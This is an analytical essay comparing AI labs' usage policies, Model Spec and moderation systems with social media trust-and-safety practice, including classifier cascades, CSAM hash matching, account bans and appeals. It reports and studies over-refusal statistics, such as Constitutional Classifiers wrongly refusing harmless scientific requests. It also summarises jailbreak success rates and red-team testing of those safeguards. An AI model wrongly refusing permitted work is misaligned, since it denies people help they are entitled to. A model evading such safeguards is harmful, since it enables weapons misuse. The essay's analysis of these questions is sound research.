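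The first Model Spec, from 2024, put mass-casualty weapons and self-harm under a single rule on "information hazards". The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommended splitting the rule because one half was much more important to follow precisely and had to withstand more determined attempts to get around it. One reader took this to mean the weapons half and disagreed about which half mattered more. The case for splitting the rule doesn't depend on that ranking, because a good answer about self-harm depends heavily on who is asking and what state they are in, while a workable design for a biological weapon is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

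### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman compared the usage policies of 30 foundation model developers as they stood in April 2024. He went through them line by line and found 127 distinct prohibitions. He counted a policy as containing a prohibition only if it used nearly identical language.

| Explicit prohibition | Policies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
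| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Eating disorder content | 4 |

The most common prohibitions were familiar from social media, and weapons came near the bottom. This pattern suggests inheritance, though the counts also partly reflect how lawyers draft policies. All 30 developers banned illegal content in general, so the nine without a specific clause on children still prohibited abuse material. Klyman suggests that the higher count for misinformation shows some developers responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The general ban weakens that inference too, because much misinformation is legal and a developer that wants to forbid it has to mention it.

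The policies differed widely. Anthropic's contained 69 of the 127 prohibitions, OpenAI's and Cohere's contained 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, contained six. Nine start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restricted political content, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Inheritance from social media rules does not explain the start-ups' choice very well, since the big platforms routinely let politicians campaign.

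Law and commerce explain other differences. Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited content that subverts state power, in language taken from Chinese regulations. Six developers barred customers from training other models on their models' outputs, and another 16 barred them from building competing services.

Social media was one possible template for usage policies, but schools, employers and public libraries also had acceptable use policies long before AI labs did. Klyman thinks one of the best comparisons is with public libraries' 3D printer rules, some of which forbid printing untraceable guns, sex toys and swastikas. Like an AI model, a 3D printer can make many things on request, and the library has to decide which to allow.

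Klyman could find out very little about how developers applied their rules. Transparency reports covered 14 developers, and ten of them gave some general details of enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions to users. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on generative AI. Social media companies regularly published enforcement figures. By 2024, labs had adopted many of the platforms' rules but not yet this practice, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's 69 prohibitions prevented more harm than a rival's 12.

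### The OpenAI and Anthropic policies in late 2026

OpenAI's changelog shows its rules becoming more like a platform's. The earliest entry, from February 2021, clarifies that customers could not build tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. The document was then called "Use case guidelines" and covered which products people could build. OpenAI added guidelines on content in November 2021. A year later it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. In February 2023 it merged the rules on products and content into one policy.

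Dave Willner, a former Facebook policy writer, joined OpenAI early in 2022, so the change from vetting customers in advance to monitoring their use mostly happened while he was there. He may have encouraged it, but the changelog doesn't include reasons, and checking every application by hand would have become impractical anyway as the number of customers grew.

OpenAI's current policy took effect on November 20, 2026, eight days after Anthropic's. Both companies forbid harassment, fraud, malicious hacking, weapons development and the sexual exploitation of children. Both now explicitly ban the promotion of eating disorders, which neither did when Klyman compared their policies.

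Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about sexual content and politics, as social media companies always have. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors, but does not generally ban erotica for adults. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic's rules on democratic processes concentrate on deception, false information and interference with voting.

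The exceptions have moved further from the platform model. Facebook's exception for health images depended on what a post showed, so any user could rely on it. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners for specific uses, including some in national security. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions by contract for government customers, and it runs programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for looser safeguards. These arrangements are more like a licence to handle dangerous chemicals than an exception in a speech code. They also let the lab check a customer's stated purpose, which it cannot do with an anonymous question.

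Usage policies also reflect commercial interests. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) begins its list of changes with clearer restrictions on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI defends these restrictions on safety grounds, since a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. That concern is real, but the restrictions also protect OpenAI from competitors.

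### Training the rules into the model

Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which apply to what users do, from model behaviour policies, which apply to the model itself. A lab can use a model behaviour policy to build its usage policy into the product, by making the model less inclined to produce what the usage policy prohibits. Facebook could remove a cruel post, but it had no comparable way to make the author less inclined to write another.

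Developers apply the written categories at several stages. They can filter a model's training data, as OpenAI did when it reduced the amount of erotic content in GPT-4's. They then use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Meta's list of risks for this stage of Llama 2, which included self-harm and eating disorders, corresponded to the usage policy in the model's licence. Developers also test the trained model. For Claude 3, Anthropic measured how often the model refused harmless requests that it had misclassified as violations. A classifier can then check prompts and answers while people use the model.

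A list of prohibitions tells the model when to refuse but not how to behave otherwise, so labs write longer documents. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an early version as meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. By October 2025, the Spec also sorted instructions by authority. OpenAI's root rules, which nobody could override, came first, followed by its system rules, developers' instructions and users' instructions. Guidelines were at the bottom, and context alone could override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate could override the guideline against swearing.

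In the October 29, 2026 version, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI also added guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what someone wants.

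In conversations about self-harm, these values guide far more of the reply than the usage policy does. Minimising harm rules out giving instructions. Care and attention to context give the model reason to notice when someone asking an innocent-looking question said ten minutes earlier that they felt hopeless. Honesty limits what it can say to comfort them. Faithfulness to intent is harder to apply, because the person may sincerely want something that would kill them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on a milder case, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. With self-harm, the model can defer to the user only within the firm limits on harm.

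Alignment researchers are interested in the same document for other reasons. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec now groups risks into manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Misalignment belongs in the second group, and the third is misuse. Under the Spec, the model should also support human oversight, accept correction and shutdown, and report signs of misalignment. A root-level rule requires it to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. Community standards needed no such rules, because a post cannot resist deletion. OpenAI puts its rules against helping a stalker and against evading developers in one text, and relies on training to make the model follow both.

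OpenAI says it emphasises values because more capable models face situations their instructions do not cover. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that these models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment. Platforms moved in the opposite direction, from loose tests like the early YouTube reviewers' family question to detailed rules, so that thousands of moderators would reach the same decision. A year before the change, OpenAI defended specific defaults on similar grounds, saying that working out every answer from higher principles was impractical for a model and made its behaviour less predictable. Better models may have made this approach more practical, but the concern about predictability still applies.

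The shift is also smaller than the new headings suggest. Most of the detailed guidance that OpenAI retired concerned style. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged. But he objects to cutting the old Spec's sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat as matters of style.

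His main criticism, which would be familiar to anyone who has trained moderators, is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Hard examples make a vague rule usable, on a platform or in a lab, and they matter more in a document that relies more on judgment.

Even a well-written Spec does not guarantee that a model will behave as it describes. OpenAI acknowledged in both 2025 and 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. When a platform's moderators misread a rule, the policy team can rewrite the guidance and brief them again. A policy writer at a lab can rewrite the text just as quickly, but researchers may then need to retrain the model and test whether it has learned the change.

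## Detecting violations with classifiers, fingerprints and human review

No amount of training makes a model refuse every forbidden request. Safeguards teams therefore scan conversations for violations, much as platforms scan posts.

A typical system starts with a small, fast classifier that checks every message and every answer. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the text belongs to a category such as self-harm. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the lab, a larger and slower model examines the text again, often along with the rest of the conversation. If that model also finds a violation, the system may block the answer, change how the chatbot responds or pass the case to a human reviewer. The reviewer's decision becomes the correct label for that text, and engineers periodically retrain the classifiers on these labeled examples to keep up with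 new slang and new kinds of abuse.

Setting the threshold trades recall, the share of real violations that a classifier catches, against precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A lower threshold catches more violations but flags more innocent conversations. The first filter needs high recall because the larger model examines only the conversations that the filter flags. Its precision can be low, since a false alarm at this stage uses only a little computing time.

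OpenAI uses this arrangement for self-harm and biology. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out any text on these subjects, which could include a student's essay. An internal tool called Safety Reasoner then compares the selected text with a detailed list of categories to decide how the chatbot should respond. Because this second check is slow, OpenAI sometimes runs it in the background while the user reads the answer, and intervenes afterwards if necessary.

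Large social media platforms have worked in a similar way for years. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms sort posts by a classifier's score, act automatically on some and send others to human reviewers. This similarity is only weak evidence that labs copied platforms, because anyone looking for rare violations in an enormous volume of text will want to run a quick check before a more thorough one.

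### Fingerprints of known files

Platforms have a simpler method, hash matching, for finding pictures and videos already identified as illegal. It compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of that material. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel does. Tools such as PhotoDNA use perceptual hashes, calculated from the visual pattern, so a resized copy still has nearly the same hash. Companies can share these hashes without sharing the pictures.

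Hash matching suits child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because the same images have tended to circulate repeatedly. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical number of these images at several hundred thousand. In the United States, platforms share hashes through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also receives their reports. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a similar exchange for violent extremism. By early 2024, its database held more than 2.3 million hashes, covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts.

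A file is added to such a list only after someone has found it and confirmed what it is, so a new photograph has no entry, however obviously illegal it is. A lab can check the images that users upload against the same lists. But an image generator produces a new picture each time, and a conversation is rarely a copy of an earlier one, so the lab needs a classifier for new material.

Generated images could also overwhelm the people who handle reports. In 2023 NCMEC received a million reports in one day for the first time because of a single viral meme, and it coped only because software grouped the copies together. Kelley and colleagues note the fear that AI could produce a similar number of images that are all different.

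### OpenAI's moderation classifier of 2022

A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described how the company had built a classifier for text going into and coming out of its models. The classifier looked for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, which any Facebook moderator would have recognised as familiar categories. It had no category for weapons, fraud or hacking.

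The categories also had a severity scale and exceptions, like those of social media platforms. Under hate, calls for violence against a group ranked as more severe than derogatory stereotypes, while neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted for comment were acceptable. Sexual content ranged from medical and educational material, which was acceptable, through erotica to anything involving minors. These subdivisions made labellers disagree less often, but they did not solve the problem of context, since "I will kill you" counted as violence even if it might have come from a novel.

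The main practical difficulty was that violations were rare. Among the prompts that OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would include about four on self-harm, far too few to train a classifier. To get started, the team had GPT-3 write examples from templates that specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. One template was for a forum post about a teenage girl's self-harm, told by a friend.

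The team then turned to active learning, which uses the current version of the classifier to help choose the examples that people label next. The team ran the classifier on a large random sample of real traffic and selected texts from that sample in three ways. Some were chosen at random, so that the training data still resembled ordinary use. Others had high scores and were therefore likely violations. The rest had scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and human labels would improve it most.

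The team compared active learning with random sampling in an experiment. Starting from 6,000 labelled public examples, they ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 texts and choosing about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning contained undesired content, against 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hateful threats, active learning found 22 times as many examples for the same amount of labelling.

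Violations were rare, which also made it hard to check the labellers' work. A labeller who marked every randomly sampled text as safe would have been right about 97% of the time. So for each category, auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier considered likely violations. To find other mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and compared each model's predictions with the labels in the other half.

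Some errors came from misleading patterns in the data. An early version classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence, apparently because groups often targeted by hate appeared mostly in hateful examples. The team wrote sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a black blanket, and labelled only the insult to people as hateful. Adding 69,000 artificial examples of this kind raised the classifier's score for hate from 0.42 to 0.55, on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall, where a perfect classifier scores 1. Some of the bias remained.

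With the full training data, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.94 on sexual content in the company's own traffic, but only 0.62 on self-harm and 0.45 on harassment. Markov and colleagues also compared it with the Perspective API, a tool for finding toxic comments on websites. OpenAI's classifier did better on a test set labelled under OpenAI's categories, while Perspective did better on most categories in a set of comments from its own developer, Jigsaw. Such scores largely measure agreement with a particular set of rules, so a classifier with an excellent score may still fit another company's policy poorly.

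These categories may not have come only from platform veterans. The paper's authors included Steven Adler and Lilian Weng, who came from OpenAI's product safety and research sides. Dave Willner had joined from the platform world about six months earlier, but he is not listed as an author or in the acknowledgments. Earlier research on abusive language drew its data mostly from Twitter, and the team used some of the resulting public datasets. A researcher who had never worked at a platform could learn its categories from these datasets and the papers that described them.

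### The people who supply the labels

OpenAI hired its labellers through outside vendors, as platforms commonly do with moderators. According to Markov and colleagues, counsellors vetted the labellers and explained the risks before they agreed to take part. The labellers had access to mental health support through the vendors and could stop at any time.

Workers gave a less reassuring account of Sama, an outsourcing firm whose staff in Kenya moderated Facebook posts and labelled text for OpenAI, including descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. In January 2023 TIME reported that the labellers on the OpenAI project took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some said the work had scarred them and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed their account of the counselling. Markov and colleagues did not name their vendors, so it is unclear whether Sama's labels were used for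 the classifier they described.

Social media companies and AI labs both bought the same kind of labour from Sama, which links the two industries more directly than a shared list of categories does. A labeller's mistake can spread further than a moderator's, which affects one post, because a classifier trained on it can repeat it across millions of conversations.

Labellers' backgrounds matter for the same reason. Markov and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counted as hate speech. The usual remedy, a majority vote, can discard the judgement of the people the speech targets.

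Later methods need fewer labels, but people still have plenty to do. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a study of Reddit's automated moderation tool in which human work moved towards monitoring the system, handling appeals, explaining decisions and adjusting the rules.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A traditional classifier learns an approximate rule from examples that people have labelled rather than from the written policy, so when the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain it. Large language models made it possible to give the classifier the policy itself.

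OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how to use GPT-4 to refine and apply a moderation rule. Policy experts write the rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, find the ambiguity in the rule and rewrite the rule to remove it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied, and can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI said this cut policy development from months to hours. Weng was the first author, and this time the acknowledgements included Willner.

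With GPT-4, a policy team could find an ambiguous rule in an afternoon, before it had affected any users. But GPT-4 and the policy's author can agree on how to apply a bad rule, so the method tests only whether a rule is clear.

In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta describe a classifier built specifically for chatbots. They argue that existing moderation tools failed to separate the risks in a user's question from those in the model's answer. If a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, the answer helps plan a crime even though the question is harmless. Llama Guard can assess the two separately, which moderators of ordinary posts rarely need to do.

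Developers can download Meta's Llama Guard and give it their own list of forbidden categories. The researchers trained the model to respect the list by sometimes removing the category that an example violated and changing the correct answer to "safe". Meta's in-house experts labelled the training data, which was small by platform standards at just under 14,000 prompts and answers.

Chakrabarti and colleagues took the idea of changing the correct answer much further with CoPE, a model from Willner's company Zentropi that classifies only whether a text violates a given policy. They trained it on the same texts under contradictory policies. One policy might ban slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The correct label for an insult then depends on the policy, so the model cannot succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

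This works only if the policies are clear. The team had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same examples. If the rewording changed a label, the team checked the example by hand and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two versions produced almost identical labels.

CoPE has 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), few enough to run on a single graphics card. On the team's own hate speech test, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91%, against 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On Ethos, a public test of hate speech, the two tied at 84%, with a later version of Llama Guard at 83%. CoPE's advantage is therefore much less clear on data that its makers did not label. It scored 73% on harassment. The team tested it only on English and left out rules that require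 judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended, as rules against fraud and deception often do.

OpenAI released its own policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to download in October 2025. Unlike CoPE, it writes out its reasoning, so developers can see why it reached a decision. OpenAI trained the internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The company often launches a product with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks, which is easier without having to retrain a classifier each time. The reasoning uses a lot of computing, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so labelling remains useful.

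OpenAI developed the public version with ROOST, the group where Vinay Rao now works. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST as a $27 million nonprofit that serves platforms without access to large companies' moderation tools. The chat platform Discord helped test the model. Labs had taken moderation methods from platforms, and platforms could now use those methods in a new form. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts for the model, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

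### Can a written policy do the moderator's job?

"Policy-as-prompt" moderation means putting a policy into a model's instructions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) criticises it on technical and political grounds. A model may not follow a platform's rules reliably, and its developer's instructions take priority over them. Besides applying rules, moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and notice when a community's norms have changed. If volunteers stop doing this work, their community loses the knowledge that made its rules sensible, and the volunteers may start rewriting the rules to suit the model.

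Neumann and colleagues argue, without running experiments, that language models should only assist human moderators because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. Parts of their paper apply less to AI labs, which control every layer of their models' instructions and do not govern themselves through volunteers. Its point about appeals applies fully, since a customer who loses access needs a person with the authority to reverse the decision.

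In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's rules, then gave several models those rules in varying detail. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model had an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. The models flagged too many posts when given short definitions of each category, and adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags.

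The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the scores. The researchers agreed with every flag Bluesky had placed on the random posts, but Bluesky had missed most of the other violations. The best model caught 67% of the violations, but 45% of its flags were wrong. Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so a few different decisions could noticeably change the scores. The researchers also decided for themselves which posts were unsafe, and Bluesky's moderators may read the rules differently.

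A version of Llama Guard scored 0.14, while the general model Meta had built it from scored 0.44. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Specialised safety training had apparently made the model worse at following someone else's rules, although Meta had promoted the original Llama Guard partly for its ability to do this.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Case as Judge* that a language model can reach different decisions on the same borderline post even when the prompt has not changed. Their alternative, developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, relies on precedents. The system summarises a new post, finds up to 16 similar cases in a library of 40,000 and labels the post by a vote among those that are close enough. If none is close enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases instead of changing the model.

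Lu and colleagues report that their system outperformed prompted models on posts that set men and women against each other. They tested it on a single platform, and people first had to annotate 100,000 posts to train the part that writes summaries. On Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues found that showing a model past decisions worked about as well as giving it the written policy but took longer and cost more. Past decisions may still be worth using when a company has many of them and needs to treat similar cases alike. A lab that has just discovered a new kind of abuse has no past decisions about it, so a written rule is quicker.

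### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare enough. If a lab handles 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 breaks a particular rule, there are 1,000 violations a day. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent conversations would find 950 violations but also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

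Now suppose the lab sends every flagged conversation to a second classifier, which keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Second classifier | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

The second check makes human review feasible. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each conversation, reviewing the first classifier's flags would take about 630 people working eight-hour shifts every day. After the second check, 12 people would be enough. But the system now misses 145 violations a day instead of 50. More than half of the remaining flags are still wrong, so the lab should not ban a customer because of a single flag.

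The calculation assumes that the second classifier can recognise the first one's mistakes. If both were trained on similar data, they may both mistake a toxicology lecture for a request to poison someone. If the second classifier kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, only about 8% of the final flags would be right. A second check is therefore most useful when it differs from the first. It could be a classifier that was trained differently or reads a different amount of the conversation, or it could be a human reviewer.

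Real data from Bluesky show the same effect in a milder form. Unsafe posts made up 2.7% of the random sample, 2,700 times the rate in the example, yet only 31% to 55% of the flags from the four main models were correct.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses the same general method to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adopted it without waiting for an incident. It writes a "constitution", a set of rules on what is and isn't allowed. Claude may help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic then generates artificial examples from these rules and trains classifiers on them. It therefore does not have to search its traffic for enough real requests to learn from, a difficulty OpenAI had in 2022.

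The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

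In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the earlier system's separate classifiers for questions and answers with a single one that reads each answer together with its question. This was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, and later replaced that front classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute, because Claude computes those numbers anyway.

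In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks the answer. The probe and the classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do, so combining them works better than using either alone.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
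|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, tested again | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold saving is relative to the single classifier, the most expensive system in the table. The saving relative to the earlier design is about 29-fold.

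The improvement in refusals is more modest than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05% in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Cunningham and colleagues retested the earlier design with updated settings, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the new system's rate was about a third lower. Refusal rates depend heavily on where engineers set the threshold. The lower rate did not reduce security, at least in testing. Over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

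In the imaginary lab with 100 million conversations a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 refusals a day. If only 1,000 of those conversations were real violations, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a refusal blocks one answer and the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands, but it would be indefensible if each refusal closed an account. Biologists and chemists probably get more wrongful refusals than average, because the probe, on its own, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

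A platform's engineers would recognise most of this system, including the written rules, the lightweight first filter and the stronger second check. They would have no equivalent of the probe, which reads the model's internal state, because a platform cannot read the thoughts of someone writing a post. Anthropic credits the probe to its interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, and published its account of the system under the heading of alignment. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave the project high-level guidance. Alignment researchers thus helped build one of Anthropic's main defences against misuse by supplying the probe.

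## Account enforcement, threat investigations and public reporting

When a classifier blocks a request, the user can rephrase it and try again. Labs therefore act against accounts as well as individual answers, and most of their sanctions resemble those used by YouTube and Facebook.

### From a blocked answer to a ban

The mildest sanction is blocking an answer. The more severe ones, in order, are a warning, a limit on what the account can do, a temporary suspension and a permanent ban. Throttling, one such limit, restricts how many requests an account can send in a given time. Appel points out that moderation is less visible in a chatbot than on social media. People notice when a platform removes their post, but a chatbot usually still replies, so the user may not realise that a rule has affected the reply.

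According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's record when it chooses a sanction. An automated system keeps that record and warns repeat offenders that they could lose their accounts, according to OpenAI's 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Trained staff usually judge the individual violations that can add up to a ban. YouTube's channel strikes work in much the same way. Uploading child sexual abuse material is serious enough for OpenAI to close an account without first imposing lesser sanctions.

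OpenAI has other sanctions because it has added platform-like features. Users can share links to their conversations and publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in a store. OpenAI can disable a link or remove a GPT from the store without restricting the rest of the account.

Users banned by OpenAI can appeal through its support service or at an email address that still begins with "trustandsafety", and a person reviews the appeals. However, the company says only that it "may" tell users the details and reasons for a decision, so they may have to guess what to argue against.

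Users can also report harmful content, as they can on a social media platform. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a test of this system in September 2025. Its researchers used the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 ChatGPT answers, including some that encouraged self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks, without identifying which one. The test used a single account, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's usual response rate. It does show that platform-style reporting fits chatbots awkwardly, because platforms built their reporting forms for complaints about other users, and these complaints were about the company's own product.

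### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Klyman compared labs' policies in 2024 and found few enforcement figures. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of that year, the first period in its half-yearly series (Anthropic, 2025), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
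|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic can ban accounts for reasons other than misuse, so the tenfold rise in bans since 2024 does not mean that misuse rose tenfold. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it banned accounts for violating its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions, the countries where it offers Claude. The total could therefore include someone who used Claude in an unsupported country to write a harmless spreadsheet formula.

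The wider description can't explain the whole increase, because it already accompanied the late 2025 figures and bans rose almost eightfold in the following six months. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so the jump could come from more users, better detection, a campaign against accounts in unsupported regions or a wave of automated sign-ups.

The figures also count accounts rather than people, so a spammer who opens a thousand accounts adds a thousand to the total. If Anthropic stopped the same spammer at sign-up, bans would fall even though its protection had improved.

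The overturn rate is hard to interpret because between 3% and 5% of bans led to an appeal in each period, and the people who appealed were not a random sample. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to contest a ban than a spammer with a thousand accounts. Applying the 10.6% rate to every ban in early 2026 would give 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably far too high. Anthropic reversed at least 42,000 bans in six months, about 25 times as many as in the previous six. Some wrongly banned users will not have appealed, and others will have lost appeals they should have won.

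Platforms reverse a much larger share of the decisions that users contest. Agence Europe, citing the European Commission, reports that platforms overturned 30% of 165 million contested moderation decisions over two years. Most of the difference may come from whether users were contesting a removed post or a closed account. A low reversal rate can also mean that the original decisions were good or that reviewers rarely disagree with their colleagues.

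None of these numbers measures how much harm Anthropic prevented. Meta's prevalence figures come closer, because they estimate how much forbidden material people still see after moderation. A lab could similarly sample conversations at random to estimate how often its model gives help that the usage policy forbids. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes such an estimate among the enforcement figures on its main transparency page.

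### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US companies make their required reports to NCMEC through its CyberTipline, which dates from 1998. The CyberTipline also takes reports from the public, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC's staff review the companies' reports and pass them to the police.

OpenAI scans every image and video that people upload to its consumer services, using hash matching for known files and classifiers for new ones. When a classifier flags a file, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a moderator reviews it. If the moderator decides it is illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to NCMEC. If not, staff check whether it breaks the usage policy.

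Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

| Source of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |
| No category given | 254 |
| Total | 15,079 |

The last category is the difference between Anthropic's total and the parts it lists, which add up to 14,825. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. Hash matching, which platforms used long before chatbots, produced about five in six of the reports.

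Anthropic's earlier figures are much lower, at 421 for late 2024, 613 for early 2025 and 5,005 for late 2025. But those figures count pieces of content, while the 2026 figure counts reports, each of which can cover several pieces. Anthropic also changed how it searched. In August 2025 it mentioned only hash matching, and by January 2026 it was also using classifiers. The WIRED article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* cautions that an increase may come from changes in a company's automated moderation or reporting criteria rather than from more abuse.

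OpenAI made 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 69% more reports than in the first half of 2025. OpenAI says these totals include some repetition, because it may report the same picture more than once if it appears in different accounts, and it sends supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case, such as the continuing abuse of a child. OpenAI's total was more than eight times Anthropic's, but ChatGPT has far more users, so the totals are of little use for judging which company is better at finding the material.

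### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

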